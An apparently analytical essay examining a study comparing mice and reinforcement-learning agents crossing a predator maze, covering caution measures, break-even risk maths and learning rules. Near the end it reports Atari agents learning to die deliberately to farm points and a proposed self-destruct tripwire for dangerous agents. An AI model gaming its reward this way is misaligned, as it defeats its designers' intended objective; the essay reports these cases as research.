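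The mice and agents differed much more in their routes than in their success rates. The agents concentrated on a few direct paths, while the mice spread through most of the arena and spent a lot of time near the entrance, the obstacles and the walls. For these comparisons, Han and colleagues used the agent that performed best in validation tests. They did not average several agents because the combined map could suggest wide exploration even if each agent kept to a narrow route, with one always crossing near the top of the arena and another near the bottom.

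*Visitation overlap* is the degree to which two sets of runs covered the same places, regardless of how often or how they did so. The overlap between mice and agents was 20.9%. Han and colleagues do not give a formula for it, but the coverage figures limit how high it could have been. The mice covered 77% of the arena and the agents 21.3%, so even if the agents had gone only where the mice went, they would have covered about 28% of the mice's territory. The reported overlap is not far below that limit. It may therefore be low mainly because the agents used so little of the arena, rather than because they preferred places the mice avoided.

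The figures for waiting come from 1,000 runs. Six steps last a second and a half, and 0.1 units is about the width of two cells. The definition of waiting could refer to the total distance travelled over the six steps or the distance travelled in a single step. On either reading, nearly three-quarters of the mice's runs did not count as waiting. Many mice set off promptly, but mice sometimes waited at the entrance, which the agents never did.

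The difference in episode length is consistent with this. The agents' runs averaged 1.8 seconds and the mice's 3.5. The mice's runs also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 10.40 steps compared with 1.77 for the agents. Some mice crossed in five steps, as fast as the quickest agents. The agents' average of 7.09 steps is below the 8 to 12 that Han and colleagues had estimated for a crossing without waiting. Runs that ended early in capture may have lowered the average, since the five-step minimum would not have removed all of them.

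Han and colleagues also measured how quickly mice and agents approached the goal before and after the predator came into view. The agents' distance to the goal fell by 0.2 to 0.4 units before the sighting and by 0.2 to 0.35 units afterwards, while the mice's fell by 0.05 to 0.15 units. The agents therefore approached the goal at about the same rate after seeing the predator as before. The mice were already moving more cautiously before they saw it, so their slower approach was not just a reaction to the sighting.

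Mice and agents may differ in how they learn as well as in how they behave. According to Han and colleagues, a mouse avoids the predator immediately and persistently after a single encounter, whereas an agent usually needs several air puffs before it changes its behaviour. They give no figures for this comparison and acknowledge that it is uneven, because evolution has equipped mice to avoid danger, while the agents' neural networks start untrained.

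### Did other algorithms behave the same way?

Han and colleagues also trained agents with two algorithms that do not build a model of the environment. DQN (Deep Q-Network) uses a neural network to estimate the Q-value of each action and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the maze, its actions were moves to particular cells instead of arbitrary coordinates. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) trains a policy alongside its value estimates and gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices, which encourages exploration.

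DQN and SAC learned less steadily than TD-MPC2 and produced less consistent routes, which is one reason Han and colleagues concentrated on TD-MPC2. They write that, with enough training, all three algorithms ended up similarly "reckless", exploring little and never waiting. Unlike TD-MPC2, DQN and SAC do not plan three steps ahead. If they behaved the same way, TD-MPC2's short planning horizon could not be the only reason for the agents' haste, and the cause would more likely be something in the task itself, such as the reward. But Han and colleagues do not report success rates, waiting rates or episode lengths for DQN or SAC, so readers cannot tell how similar the three algorithms were.

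### Policies fitted to the mice's runs

To compare decisions as well as routes, Han and colleagues needed a policy that represented the mice. They tried to learn one from recordings of real mice crossing the arena, using *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience.

The simplest approach described is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a program to predict what a mouse did in each recorded situation. The resulting policy copied some aspects of the mice's behaviour but could not solve the task. A small mistake can lead such a policy to a position the mice rarely or never visited, where it has no good example to copy.

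The other methods also use the reward, which creates a different problem. An algorithm may assign a high Q-value to an action that no mouse ever took, and the recordings contain no data to correct it. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) addresses this by lowering the Q-values of actions that the new policy favours, relative to those of actions in the data. COMBO does something similar but also learns a model of the environment to help it plan. Both methods reproduced the basic shape of the mice's routes but not their waiting.

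Only Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) reproduced both. IQL avoids estimating the value of untried actions. For each situation, it learns a value $V(s)$ from the Q-values of the actions that the mice actually took, using a lopsided measure of error:

$$L_2^{\tau}(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when the action's Q-value is below the current estimate $V(s)$, and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is 0.9, an action better than the estimate counts nine times as much as one equally far below it. The estimate is therefore closer to the values of the better actions in the recordings, without going beyond them.

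Han and colleagues think CQL and COMBO did not reproduce the mice's waiting because they emphasised reward too much, which made them too aggressive. If so, the result suggests that the maze's reward gives little reason to wait, since both algorithms were trained on recordings of mice waiting and still dropped the behaviour when they optimised that reward. This explanation is tentative because Han and colleagues do not report how often each fitted policy waited, and they warn that they had too few mouse recordings to learn a fully accurate policy. The difference could also come from how well each algorithm worked with limited data. IQL's success shows that a program can imitate the mice's waiting, but not that waiting brought the mice more reward.

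They then used the IQL policy as a stand-in for the mice and measured how far the agent's policy was from it. Their measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action in the same state:

$$KL(\pi_{\text{IQL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}}) = \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{IQL}}(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{IQL}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid s)}$$

The result is zero when the two policies are identical and has no upper limit. Its average over a sample of states was 6.4386. If the logarithm is natural, this means actions drawn from the IQL policy were typically about 600 times as likely under that policy as under the agent's.

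This measure is very sensitive to actions that one policy almost never takes. Suppose the only actions are waiting and going, and the mouse-like policy waits 27.7% of the time. If the agent waits once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 1.3. If it waits once in a million times, the divergence is about 3.2, although an observer watching a few hundred runs would probably see no difference between the two agents. The large value of 6.44 therefore confirms that the agent rarely does some of the things the mouse-like policy does, but it is a poor measure of how much their typical behaviour differs. Han and colleagues also don't report the divergence between two separately trained agents, or between policies fitted to different mice, which would show how large a value to expect from ordinary variation.

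## How well do the measures show caution in mice and recklessness in agents?

Han and colleagues' conclusion that their agents lack a self-preservation instinct assumes that the mice waited and took roundabout routes because of the predator, and that the agents ran straight for the goal because capture mattered too little to them. The mice's waiting at the entrance is good evidence for the claim about mice. Wall-following, coverage and episode length are weaker evidence, because mice and agents would probably differ on all three even without a predator. None of these measures can establish the claim about agents, because an agent may also run straight if it has not learned how dangerous the route is or cannot use what it would see while waiting.

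### Wall-following

Han and colleagues treat wall-following as a sign of caution and say it corresponds to measures of anxiety. For this link they cite Mugan and MacIver (2020), which is mainly about how prey plan their escapes. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, list wall-following among the "habitual behavioral strategies" that the robot disrupted in the arena with obstacles. More wall-following would suggest less fear in that arena, but more fear in the open arena, where mice moved to the walls when the robot appeared.

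Han and colleagues' explanation of why the mice follow walls also weakens the link between wall-following and caution. Their modified agents still used the centre of the arena more than mice did. The researchers suggest that an agent stops needing the wall once it has learned the arena, while mice keep following it "regardless of task mastery", probably because of innate tendencies. If that is right, the high rate of wall-following reflects the general behaviour of rodents more than how these mice judged this predator.

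The shape of the arena gives mice another reason to follow walls. The entrance and exit are at opposite corners of the hexagon, so a mouse can get from one to the other by following the walls in either direction. It does not need to find a path through the obstacles, which might be hard in the dim light that Lai and colleagues used. The agents receive their coordinates and their distance to the goal at every step, so they do not need a wall to guide them.

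Waiting could also inflate the figure for wall-following. The area counted as close to a wall covers about 41% of a regular hexagon and includes the floor around the entrance. A mouse that waited there for about three seconds and then ran straight through the middle would count as a wall-follower. But far more runs counted as wall-following than included a wait near the start, so waiting can explain only part of the figure.

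It is also unclear why wall-following was so common if the robot was present, because Lai and colleagues' mice took varied routes through the middle at that stage. Han and colleagues may have included recordings from days without the robot, or from mice that behaved differently, but they do not say which phases of the experiment their runs came from.

### Episode length, coverage and waiting

A preference for walls would also lengthen episodes. The straight route across the arena is 234 centimetres long, while the route along the wall follows three sides of the hexagon and is about 351 centimetres. At 98.5 centimetres per second, the average speed Lai and colleagues measured with the robot present, the straight route takes about 9.5 of the simulation's quarter-second steps and the wall route about 14.3. A mouse that followed the wall at that speed without hesitating would therefore take about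 as long as the mice's average episode of 14.04 steps. The length of the route could account for much of the difference in episode length, which Han and colleagues suggest may reflect caution or deliberate planning.

The same habit could explain why the mice approached the goal more slowly before they saw the predator. From the entrance, the walls run at 60 degrees to the straight route, so at first a mouse following a wall gets closer to the goal only half as fast as a mouse running straight at the same speed.

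The agents may also have run faster than the mice. An agent that covered 234 centimetres in the average 7.09 steps would have moved at about 132 centimetres per second, while Lai and colleagues' mice averaged 119.2 centimetres per second even without the robot. Runs cut short by capture could explain part of the difference, and Han and colleagues say they scaled the agents' speed to that of the mice. Any remaining speed advantage would make a dash safer for an agent than for a mouse.

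Excluding long episodes may have made the mice look less cautious than they were. Han and colleagues left out episodes longer than 50 steps, or 12.5 seconds, as outliers unlikely to show meaningful exploration. These may have included some of the most careful runs, since in Lai and colleagues' main example of peeking, the mouse was still looking out from behind an obstacle at 10.28 seconds.

The comparison of coverage has a different problem, because the figure for mice probably combines several animals. Han and colleagues avoided combining agents so as not to exaggerate how widely each one explored, but the same objection applies to mice. They describe eight mice and do not break the results down by animal, so the 77% for mice probably includes runs from several of them. Lai and colleagues' data show how this can mislead. After the robot had gone, the mice as a group used two main routes,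 one along each wall, although the typical mouse used only one. With the robot present, however, the typical mouse had four groups of similar routes. Individual mice therefore did vary their paths, and combining them is unlikely to explain the whole gap between mice and agents.

Coverage would be an uncertain sign of caution even if it were measured accurately. A lost mouse or an untrained agent moving at random would also cover much of the arena. Low coverage means that an agent has settled on a few routes, which could be reckless or safe.

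Waiting at the entrance is the most convincing of these measures because it does not depend on how direct the route is. It also fits the extra pauses near the entrance that Lai and colleagues recorded when the robot was present, although their mice sometimes paused there without it. The agent never waited in 1,000 runs, so if the runs were independent, its true rate of waiting was very probably below 0.3%. Han and colleagues have therefore shown a real difference in waiting, but not its cause.

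### The gap in success rates

The 86% success rate for mice may not be a new measurement. Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) reported the same rate for two male mice over 230 runs, with the same capture distance of 27.5 centimetres, in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*. Han and colleagues don't give a source or a number of runs for their figure. They describe eight mice, four of each sex, which matches Lai and colleagues' group.

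Lai and colleagues do not report a success rate, but their data could produce a similar one. They recorded 178 attacks by the robot. If all of these came from the 1,248 runs they analysed with the robot among obstacles, and no run included more than one, the mice would have avoided attack in 86% of those runs. If the attacks were spread over all 1,941 runs with the robot, the rate would be 91%. Alternatively, Han and colleagues may have collected new data, since they write that each mouse had several sessions a day, while Lai and colleagues' mice had one each weekday.

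A rate from two mice is weak evidence about mice in general. Both of Espinosa and colleagues' mice were also controls in another experiment, for which they had skull surgery and daily saline injections. If the 230 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way, and the agents' rate of about 80% would fall just outside the mice's range. But runs by the same mouse are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

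If both figures are accurate, the predator caught the agents in 20 runs out of 100 and the mice in 14. That is about 40% more captures, a real difference in safety. But Han and colleagues do not report how often prey that ignored the predator would reach the goal, so it is hard to tell how reckless an 80% success rate is. If such prey also succeeded in 80% of runs, the agents would have learned almost nothing useful about avoiding capture, whereas a rate of only 50% would mean they had learned a good deal, even though they rarely looked cautious.

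The planning programs that Espinosa and colleagues tested in simulation were caught less often than the agents, which suggests that the agents could have avoided more captures if the two simulations were equally difficult. But those programs started with a model of the predator, so the agents may have done worse as much from poor knowledge of the predator as from a willingness to be caught.

### An air puff in place of death

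Han and colleagues write that agents readily risk "death" (their quotation marks) for small gains in efficiency. But the penalty for capture is only as large as the bonus for reaching the goal, so it does not represent anything like death. The agents' behaviour under this reward cannot show how they would act if the penalty were much larger.

The puff did not kill the mice either, but Lai and colleagues defend the robot as a substitute for a predator. They argue that mice have no reason to take an unknown pursuer for anything but a predator, and that the robot's low speed probably matters more than its lack of a lethal bite. The first argument does not fit their own pilot test, in which mice climbed onto the pursuing robot while its puff was switched off. The puff made the robot frightening, so how much the mice disliked the puff matters to the comparison.

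Thirst should have made the mice more willing to take risks, so if they still waited and took detours, the puff may have been worse for them than the equal reward and penalty suggest. Researchers could test this by varying the strength of the puff and the amount of water until the mice stopped crossing, then training agents with a penalty in the same proportion. Without such a test, we can't rule out that mice and agents behaved differently because the stakes were different.

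Housing may also have mattered. Lai and colleagues housed their mice alone. In looming-disk experiments by Lenzi and colleagues, housing mice alone made them much readier to flee. Group-housed mice might have crossed the arena less cautiously, which would have reduced the gap between the mice and the agents.

### Learning from a single encounter

The physical experiments suggest that Han and colleagues exaggerate when they claim, without giving numbers, that a single encounter teaches a mouse to avoid the predator persistently. Lai and colleagues reported 178 attacks on eight mice, an average of about 22 each, although some may have come moments apart in the same encounter. Espinosa and colleagues' 86% survival rate means that their two mice were captured about 32 times in total, even after several days of practice with the robot.

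A mouse can learn to fear the robot after one puff and still get caught later, so these numbers do not rule out very fast learning. In Lai and colleagues' pilot test, the mice seem to have learned to keep away within one half-hour session with the puff switched on, but they may have needed more than one puff. A direct test would compare each mouse's distance from the robot just before and just after its first puff.

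### Missing controls

The most useful missing comparison is between agents that differ only in the penalty for capture during training. Han and colleagues trained all their standard agents with a penalty of −1 and used larger penalties only in their modified agents. If a moderately larger penalty made the standard agents wait, their haste would reflect the designer's choice of reward. If they still ran straight under a very large penalty, the cause would more likely be how they learned or what they could observe.

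The agents may gain little from stopping to look because they cannot remember what they saw. Han and colleagues could test this by giving an agent its last few observations or a *recurrent network*, which carries information from one step to the next. If the agent then began to wait, with the same reward, its earlier failure to wait would have come from a lack of information rather than the lack of a reason to avoid capture.

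Runs without a predator would show how much of each difference between mice and agents is related to danger. Lai and colleagues recorded 2,238 such runs after removing the robot, and Han and colleagues could train agents in an empty arena. Mice and agents can also differ in tasks where safety is not the issue. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) compares how well they cope with visual changes and reports that mice perform steadily even when visual input is poor. Guimaraes (2025) compares how mice, humans and AI agents navigate a different maze. Neither study repeats the predator experiment.

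Another difference is that the mice learned the arena before they met the robot, while the agents faced a predator from their first run. The mice may therefore have kept using routes they learned when the arena was safe. Training agents in the same order would show whether it affects their response to the predator.

Testing the agents in other mazes would show whether their straight runs depend on where the obstacles are. Lai and colleagues' software generated 500 random layouts at each of 14 levels of clutter, so a simulation could cover many more mazes than an experiment with mice. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one predator-prey task and call their work exploratory.

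Finally, separate results for each mouse and for several trained agents would show how much individuals vary. Han and colleagues chose the agent that performed best in validation, and that agent may not be typical. Lai and colleagues put their recordings online, so other researchers could calculate coverage, wall-following and waiting for each mouse without repeating the experiment.

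## Why would a trained agent accept capture to save a few steps?

An agent that runs straight across the maze trades some safety for time. The reward that Han and colleagues gave their agents determines how much extra risk of capture a saved step is worth. A short calculation can therefore show whether the agents were reckless given that reward, or only compared with mice.

### The break-even risk

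Suppose the agent can choose between two routes to the goal. The direct route takes $n$ steps and ends in capture with probability $p$. The safe route takes $\Delta$ steps longer and never ends in capture. Reaching the goal brings +1, and capture brings $-k$ and ends the run. If a capture also comes at about step $n$, the expected return of the direct route is:

$$\gamma^{n}\left[(1-p) - pk\right] = \gamma^{n}\left[1 - p(1+k)\right]$$

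The safe route is worth $\gamma^{n+\Delta}$. Dividing both by $\gamma^{n}$ shows that the direct route is at least as good when $1 - p(1+k) \geq \gamma^{\Delta}$, or:

$$p \leq \frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta}}{1+k}$$

The numerator is the share of the goal's value that the agent loses by arriving $\Delta$ steps later. The denominator is the total loss from a capture, which is the penalty plus the value of the goal that the agent can no longer reach.

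In the maze, $k$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.995. The agents' runs averaged about 7 steps and the mice's about 14, so $\Delta$ is 7. Since $0.995^{7} \approx 0.966$, the agent should accept a capture risk of up to about 1.7% to save those seven steps, or about a quarter of a percentage point per step.

Below that threshold, a well-trained agent would not hesitate, because an agent that maximises expected return always takes the better option, however small its advantage, apart from any randomness it keeps for exploration. If the direct route carried a 1% risk, a perfect agent would never wait at the entrance, and the predator would catch it about once in a hundred runs. So the failure of Han and colleagues' agents to wait does not by itself show that they had learned badly.

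The designer can move the threshold a long way by changing the discount factor or the penalty. For a saving of seven steps, it is:

| Discount factor | No penalty ($k=0$) | $k=1$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 52% | 26% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 6.8% | 3.4% | 0.62% |
| 0.995 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.999 | 0.70% | 0.35% | 0.06% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, running a one-in-four risk of capture to save less than two seconds would maximize the objective the designer set. The agent would gain nothing by arriving early if the discount factor were 1, so it should then accept no extra risk.

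### Did the agents' speed pay for their captures?

The agents took a far larger risk than 1.7%, since they failed in about 20% of runs. But the mice's slower runs were not perfectly safe either, with failures in 14%. If the slower route ends in capture with probability $q$, the break-even risk on the direct route rises to:

$$p \leq \frac{1-\gamma^{\Delta}}{1+k} + \gamma^{\Delta} q$$

With $q = 0.14$, this comes to 15.2%, so to save seven steps an agent should accept about 1.2 percentage points more risk than the mice did. The actual difference was about 6 points.

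A seven-step run with a 20% risk of capture earns a reward of 0.966 × (0.80 − 0.20), or about 0.58. A fourteen-step run with a 14% risk earns 0.932 × (0.86 − 0.14), or about 0.67. If mouse-like caution had worked as well in the simulation as it did in the arena, it would have earned the agents about 16% more reward. On these figures, the training objective explains only a small part of their recklessness.

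The agents behaved as if each step of delay reduced the goal's value by 2.6%, although their discount factor reduced it by only 0.5%. The mild penalty for capture does not explain this difference. Even with no penalty, so that a captured agent lost only the chance to reach the goal, the slower runs would have earned slightly more reward than the faster ones.

These results depend on small differences between uncertain figures. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

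| Assumption | Fast run | Slow run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported figures | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Capture costs only the missed goal | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| The agents succeed in 85% of runs, not 80% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mouse-like runs succeed in 81.5%, not 86% | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mouse-like runs take 43 steps, not 14 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Whether the agents were right to hurry depends most on their success rate, which Han and colleagues give only as "about 80%". At 85%, hurrying would have been the right choice. The length of the slow runs matters much less. Han and colleagues left runs of more than 50 steps out of their average, but the true average would have to be three times the reported one to erase the advantage of caution.

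The least certain assumption is that caution would work equally well in the simulation. Lai and colleagues' mice peeked round obstacles during their pauses, which could let them see where the robot was. The agents may have gained less from pausing, since Han and colleagues describe no memory that would let the agents track the predator once it was out of sight.

The calculation also assumes that capture ends the run, which Han and colleagues do not state. One of the agent's inputs records whether the predator has already puffed it, and this input would be of little use if every puff ended the run. If the run continued and the agent could still collect its +1, a single capture would cancel out the reward for the goal. The returns would then be close to those in the table's second row, and the break-even risk against a perfectly safe route would double to 3.4%. However, Han and colleagues give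 the +1 for reaching the goal "without capture", which suggests that a captured agent could not collect it. The environment's code would settle the question. PyPI, a public repository of Python software, offers the source code of a simulator for this research platform under the name *cellworld game*.

### The same reward, but different risks

A later experiment in the same kind of arena strengthens the case that the agents learned poorly. In *D2 Actor Critic*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained TD-MPC2, SAC and a new algorithm called D2AC, all with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for capture. They trained each algorithm five times for 50,000 steps, half as long as in the original study, and tested the agents over 2,000 runs. They also tested the agents on a map not used in training.

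| Algorithm | Survival, training map | Survival, new map | Arena visited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TD-MPC2 | 72.3% | 62.4% | 31.3% |
| SAC | 86.4% | 76.0% | 35.1% |
| D2AC | 87.1% | 90.7% | 44.6% |

SAC and D2AC survived about as often as the mice, while the predator caught TD-MPC2 about twice as often as either of them. Since all three agents had the same rewards, the difference must come from how they learned. With the discount factor from the original study, SAC's runs would have had to be almost 100 steps (about 24 seconds) longer than TD-MPC2's before the delay outweighed its higher survival rate. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the runs took, but a gap that large is unlikely in an arena that a mouse can cross in two or three seconds.

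D2AC was safer than the other agents, even though it is equally risk neutral. It predicts a whole distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, but it still chooses its actions by the average of that distribution.

The experiment is imperfect evidence about the original agents. "Survival" may include runs in which the agent avoided the predator but never reached the goal, which would earn no reward. TD-MPC2 may also have needed more training than the other two algorithms. Its survival rate was 72.3% after 50,000 steps, compared with about 80% after 100,000 in the original study. This difference is consistent with an algorithm that was still learning, although the two studies may have used different maps.

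SAC was apparently about as safe as a mouse, which is also hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' statement that it ended up as "reckless" as TD-MPC2, unless it ran just as directly but dodged the predator better. It visited only slightly more of the arena than TD-MPC2, which fits that explanation.

### What the agents may have failed to learn

TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, which is too short to include the benefit of a one-second wait. This short horizon alone probably does not explain its lower survival rate, because SAC does not plan ahead at all and survived more often. A short plan does little harm if the Q-value at the end of it is accurate, because the Q-value covers everything that comes later. If the Q-value is wrong, a three-step plan is too short to reveal the mistake.

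Planning can make such mistakes more damaging. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.6, and the agent's estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. The action with the highest estimate will look as if it is worth about 0.68, and the agent will choose it because of the error. Zhang and colleagues describe this overestimation as a well-known flaw of Q-learning. Their algorithm, D2AC, counters it by keeping two estimates and learning from the lower one. When they removed this safeguard, D2AC performed worse on three simulated walking and movement tasks, but they did not repeat the test in the maze. Overestimation is a plausible but unproven reason for TD-MPC2's captures.

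Han and colleagues suggest that agents give too little weight to "rare but fatal risks", but capture ends one run in five, so it is not rare. Over 100,000 steps of training, the predator must have caught the agent hundreds of times, perhaps thousands. The agent probably had much less experience of waiting and then choosing a better route.

An agent would need many runs to learn that waiting is better on average, because most runs end at about +1 or −1 and the averages differ by only 0.09. On the reported figures, it would need roughly 480 runs of each kind before the advantage of the slower runs reached two standard errors. An agent that mostly dashed in its early runs, and usually succeeded, would soon dash almost every time and stop collecting the slower runs it needed for the comparison.

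More exploration could help with this, but Zhang and colleagues' results offer only weak support. D2AC visited more of the arena than SAC, but it did not survive clearly more often on the training map, given the variation between training runs. It did much better on the new map, where both of the other algorithms got worse. The visits were also recorded after training, so they show how varied the final routes were, not how much the agents explored while learning.

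Lack of memory also makes waiting difficult. While an agent stands still at the entrance and the predator stays out of sight, none of the inputs that Han and colleagues describe changes. If the agent's choice depends only on those inputs, it can't follow the rule "wait for one second, then go", because it can't tell its first step of waiting from its fourth. If it always makes the same choice in the same situation, it must either leave at once or stand there until the predator appears. With some randomness, it can wait for a random length of time, but it still can't base its decision to leave on how long it has waited.

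This could help explain why the agents never waited. But it doesn't make waiting impossible, because Han and colleagues' modified agents waited in some runs and, as far as the paper says, had the same inputs. It also does little to explain the captures, because if SAC had the same inputs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an agent without memory can survive as often as a mouse.

### How the learning rule changes the distance from danger

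Even a simple learning rule can determine how close an agent goes to danger. The standard demonstration is the cliff-walking example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent crosses a grid twelve squares wide and four high, starting in the bottom left corner and finishing in the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. There is no discounting. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

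Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. During training, both usually choose the action with the highest Q-value but make a random move one time in ten. They differ only in the target towards which they adjust each Q-value:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will make the best possible move next. Sarsa instead uses $a'$, the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. Sarsa is named after the sequence in its update: state, action, reward, state, action.

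Q-learning learns the route along the cliff edge, which is best for an agent that never moves at random. But during training, one move in ten is random and a quarter of random moves go down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the cliff at each square along the edge, or about 22% across ten squares. Each fall loses 100 points, so the agent loses an average of about 22 points per attempt by taking the edge route, which saves only 4. Sarsa's Q-values include these falls, so Sarsa learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training.

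The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* describes the same problem for a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The best route may pass close to the stairs, but that route is dangerous while the robot still makes exploratory moves.

Sarsa keeps away from the cliff because its value estimates account for the random moves it makes during training. Sarsa and Q-learning receive the same penalty for falling, so Sarsa's safer route doesn't reflect a stronger drive for self-preservation. If the random moves gradually stopped, both algorithms would end up taking the path along the cliff's edge.

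In the maze, DQN uses the same kind of target as Q-learning. TD-MPC2's target uses the action from its policy, but a separate planner chooses what the agent does, so the Q-values may not reflect every slip the agent makes while exploring. Both algorithms could therefore lead agents closer to danger than Sarsa would. Training a Sarsa agent would have tested this idea, but Han and colleagues did not do so.

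The learning rule explains why an agent passes close to the predator better than it explains why the agent gets caught. A Q-learning agent walks along the cliff edge without falling once its random moves stop. The predator's movements are part of the environment, and both learning rules take them into account. If the trained agents made few random moves, those moves can explain only a few of the captures.

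### Does an agent need a future to be careful?

A maze agent has less to lose from capture than a mouse does, because capture ends only one short run rather than a life. Behavioural ecologists have studied how the value of an animal's future affects the risks it takes. In 1994 the mathematical ecologist Colin Clark proposed the *asset-protection principle*. *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002) sets out its two main predictions. Animals should avoid predators more as they build up assets, meaning anything that adds to their expected reproduction, such as body size or stored energy. They should also accept more danger as the feeding season goes on.

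Clark derived the principle from dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the season and works backwards to find the best choice at each earlier point. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from experience the same kind of values that dynamic programming calculates.

A simplified example shows where both predictions come from. Suppose an animal has assets worth $A$ and expects to gain another $F$ before the season ends. It can now take a meal worth 1, with a probability $p$ of being killed. If it eats and survives, it will have $A + F + 1$, and if it hides it will have $A + F$. Eating is worth the danger when:

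$$p \leq \frac{1}{A + F + 1}$$

The animal should accept a risk of up to 5% when it has assets of 4 and 15 still to gain. At the end of the season, with the same assets and nothing left to gain, it should accept up to 20%. If its assets have grown to 19 by then, the limit is again 5%.

Han and colleagues' agent gets its only positive reward at the end of a run, so it has no assets to protect during the run. Its objective also doesn't include later runs. The principle therefore seems at first to explain the agent's boldness. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that their agents behave this way because failure is never permanent.

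But giving the agent a future would not necessarily make it careful. Suppose each successful run led straight into another, and capture ended the whole series. A detour would then delay every later reward as well as the current one. If rewards come at a steady rate and $T$ steps remain, saving $\Delta$ steps is worth a fraction $\Delta/T$ of the agent's future rewards, so it should accept about that much risk of capture. A discount factor of 0.995 gives the agent an effective future of only 200 steps, however long the series lasts, so it should accept about a 3.5% risk to save seven steps. That is about twice the risk it should accept in a single run, because the −1 penalty would be small compared with the rewards at stake.

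The result changes if the future is long and later rewards keep their full value. A half-hour session, like those of the mice, has 7,200 steps. At the start, an agent that does not discount future rewards should accept a risk of only about 1 in 1,000 to save seven steps. With a minute left, it should accept almost 3%, which matches Clark's prediction about the end of the season. An agent that has only one run and does not discount should accept no extra risk, since it has no reason to hurry. The risk an agent should accept therefore depends on the value of the time it saves compared with everything it stands to lose.

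An agent also doesn't need the explicit notion of mortality that Han and colleagues find missing. According to Martin and colleagues, an agent can weigh death correctly without representing it. The maze agent likewise needs only accurate Q-values for the actions that lead to capture.

### When dying pays

Martin and colleagues showed that shifting all rewards below zero turns an agent from avoiding death to seeking it. A designer could accidentally cause the same reversal in the maze by subtracting a little reward at each step, as designers often do to encourage an agent to finish quickly. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that wandered until the 300-step limit without finding the goal would lose about 1.56 after discounting. If capture ended the run, an agent that ran into the predator at once would lose only 1. Early in training, before it could reliably find the goal, the agent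 might learn to seek out the predator. Han and colleagues' reward avoids this because ordinary steps carry no penalty, so even a run that never reaches the goal is better than a capture. Their agents had no incentive to get caught, and their captures were an unwanted result of the routes they took.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use the reversal deliberately. An agent with only negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this would not require anyone to specify in advance what counts as dangerous. They offer the proposal tentatively and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, so designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

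Some agents have learned to let themselves die because it earned them more reward. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a case from Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. On the first level, the player can easily outrun the coyote. Some agents instead learned to let themselves be killed at a precise moment, which sent them back to repeat part of that level. They scored more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

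When these agents died in Road Runner, they lost a life but could keep scoring. In the break-even formula, this corresponds to a negative $k$, meaning that capture brings a net gain. The strategy was still a poor one, because mastering the second level would eventually have earned the agents more. *Trial without Error* calls it a local optimum, one that no small change improves, and adds that a human player would never get stuck in it. The study tried to prevent such deaths with a neural network trained to block fatal moves. But an agent that keeps exploring may find a way of dying that looks unlike the network's training examples, and then learn the strategy again.

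## What happened when the maze agents were trained to fear capture?

Han and colleagues tried three ways of making their TD-MPC2 agents more cautious. They gave captures more weight in training, then penalised surprising events, and finally penalised states in which the choice of action made a large difference. Only the last change made the agents wait at the entrance, and there is no published evidence that waiting helped them survive.

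### Giving captures more weight

TD-MPC2 normally draws its training batches at random from the replay buffer, its stored record of past steps, so captures make up about the same share of a batch as of the buffer. If a fifth of runs end in capture and a run lasts about seven steps, about one step in 35 is a capture, or about 14 in a batch of 512.

Han and colleagues first tried *prioritised experience replay*, a common method that trains the agent more often on steps whose outcome it predicted badly. After 50,000 training steps, the average reward was about 5 higher, but the agents behaved much as before. The size of the increase is puzzling, because if every run earns between −1 and +1, the average reward per run cannot rise by more than 2. The researchers may have added up the rewards from several runs. Or the predator may have been able to capture an agent several times in one run, which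 would mean that capture did not end the run, although the break-even formula assumes it does.

Han and colleagues' own method, the Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, imitates the extra weight that rodents give to bad experiences. It fills a fixed share of every batch with steps that brought a negative reward. They tested shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, using five random seeds, and 50% worked best over the first 5,000 steps. That is only a twentieth of the full training, and the agent moved at random for the first 1,000. They acknowledge that the fixed share mainly helps early in training and can become counterproductive later.

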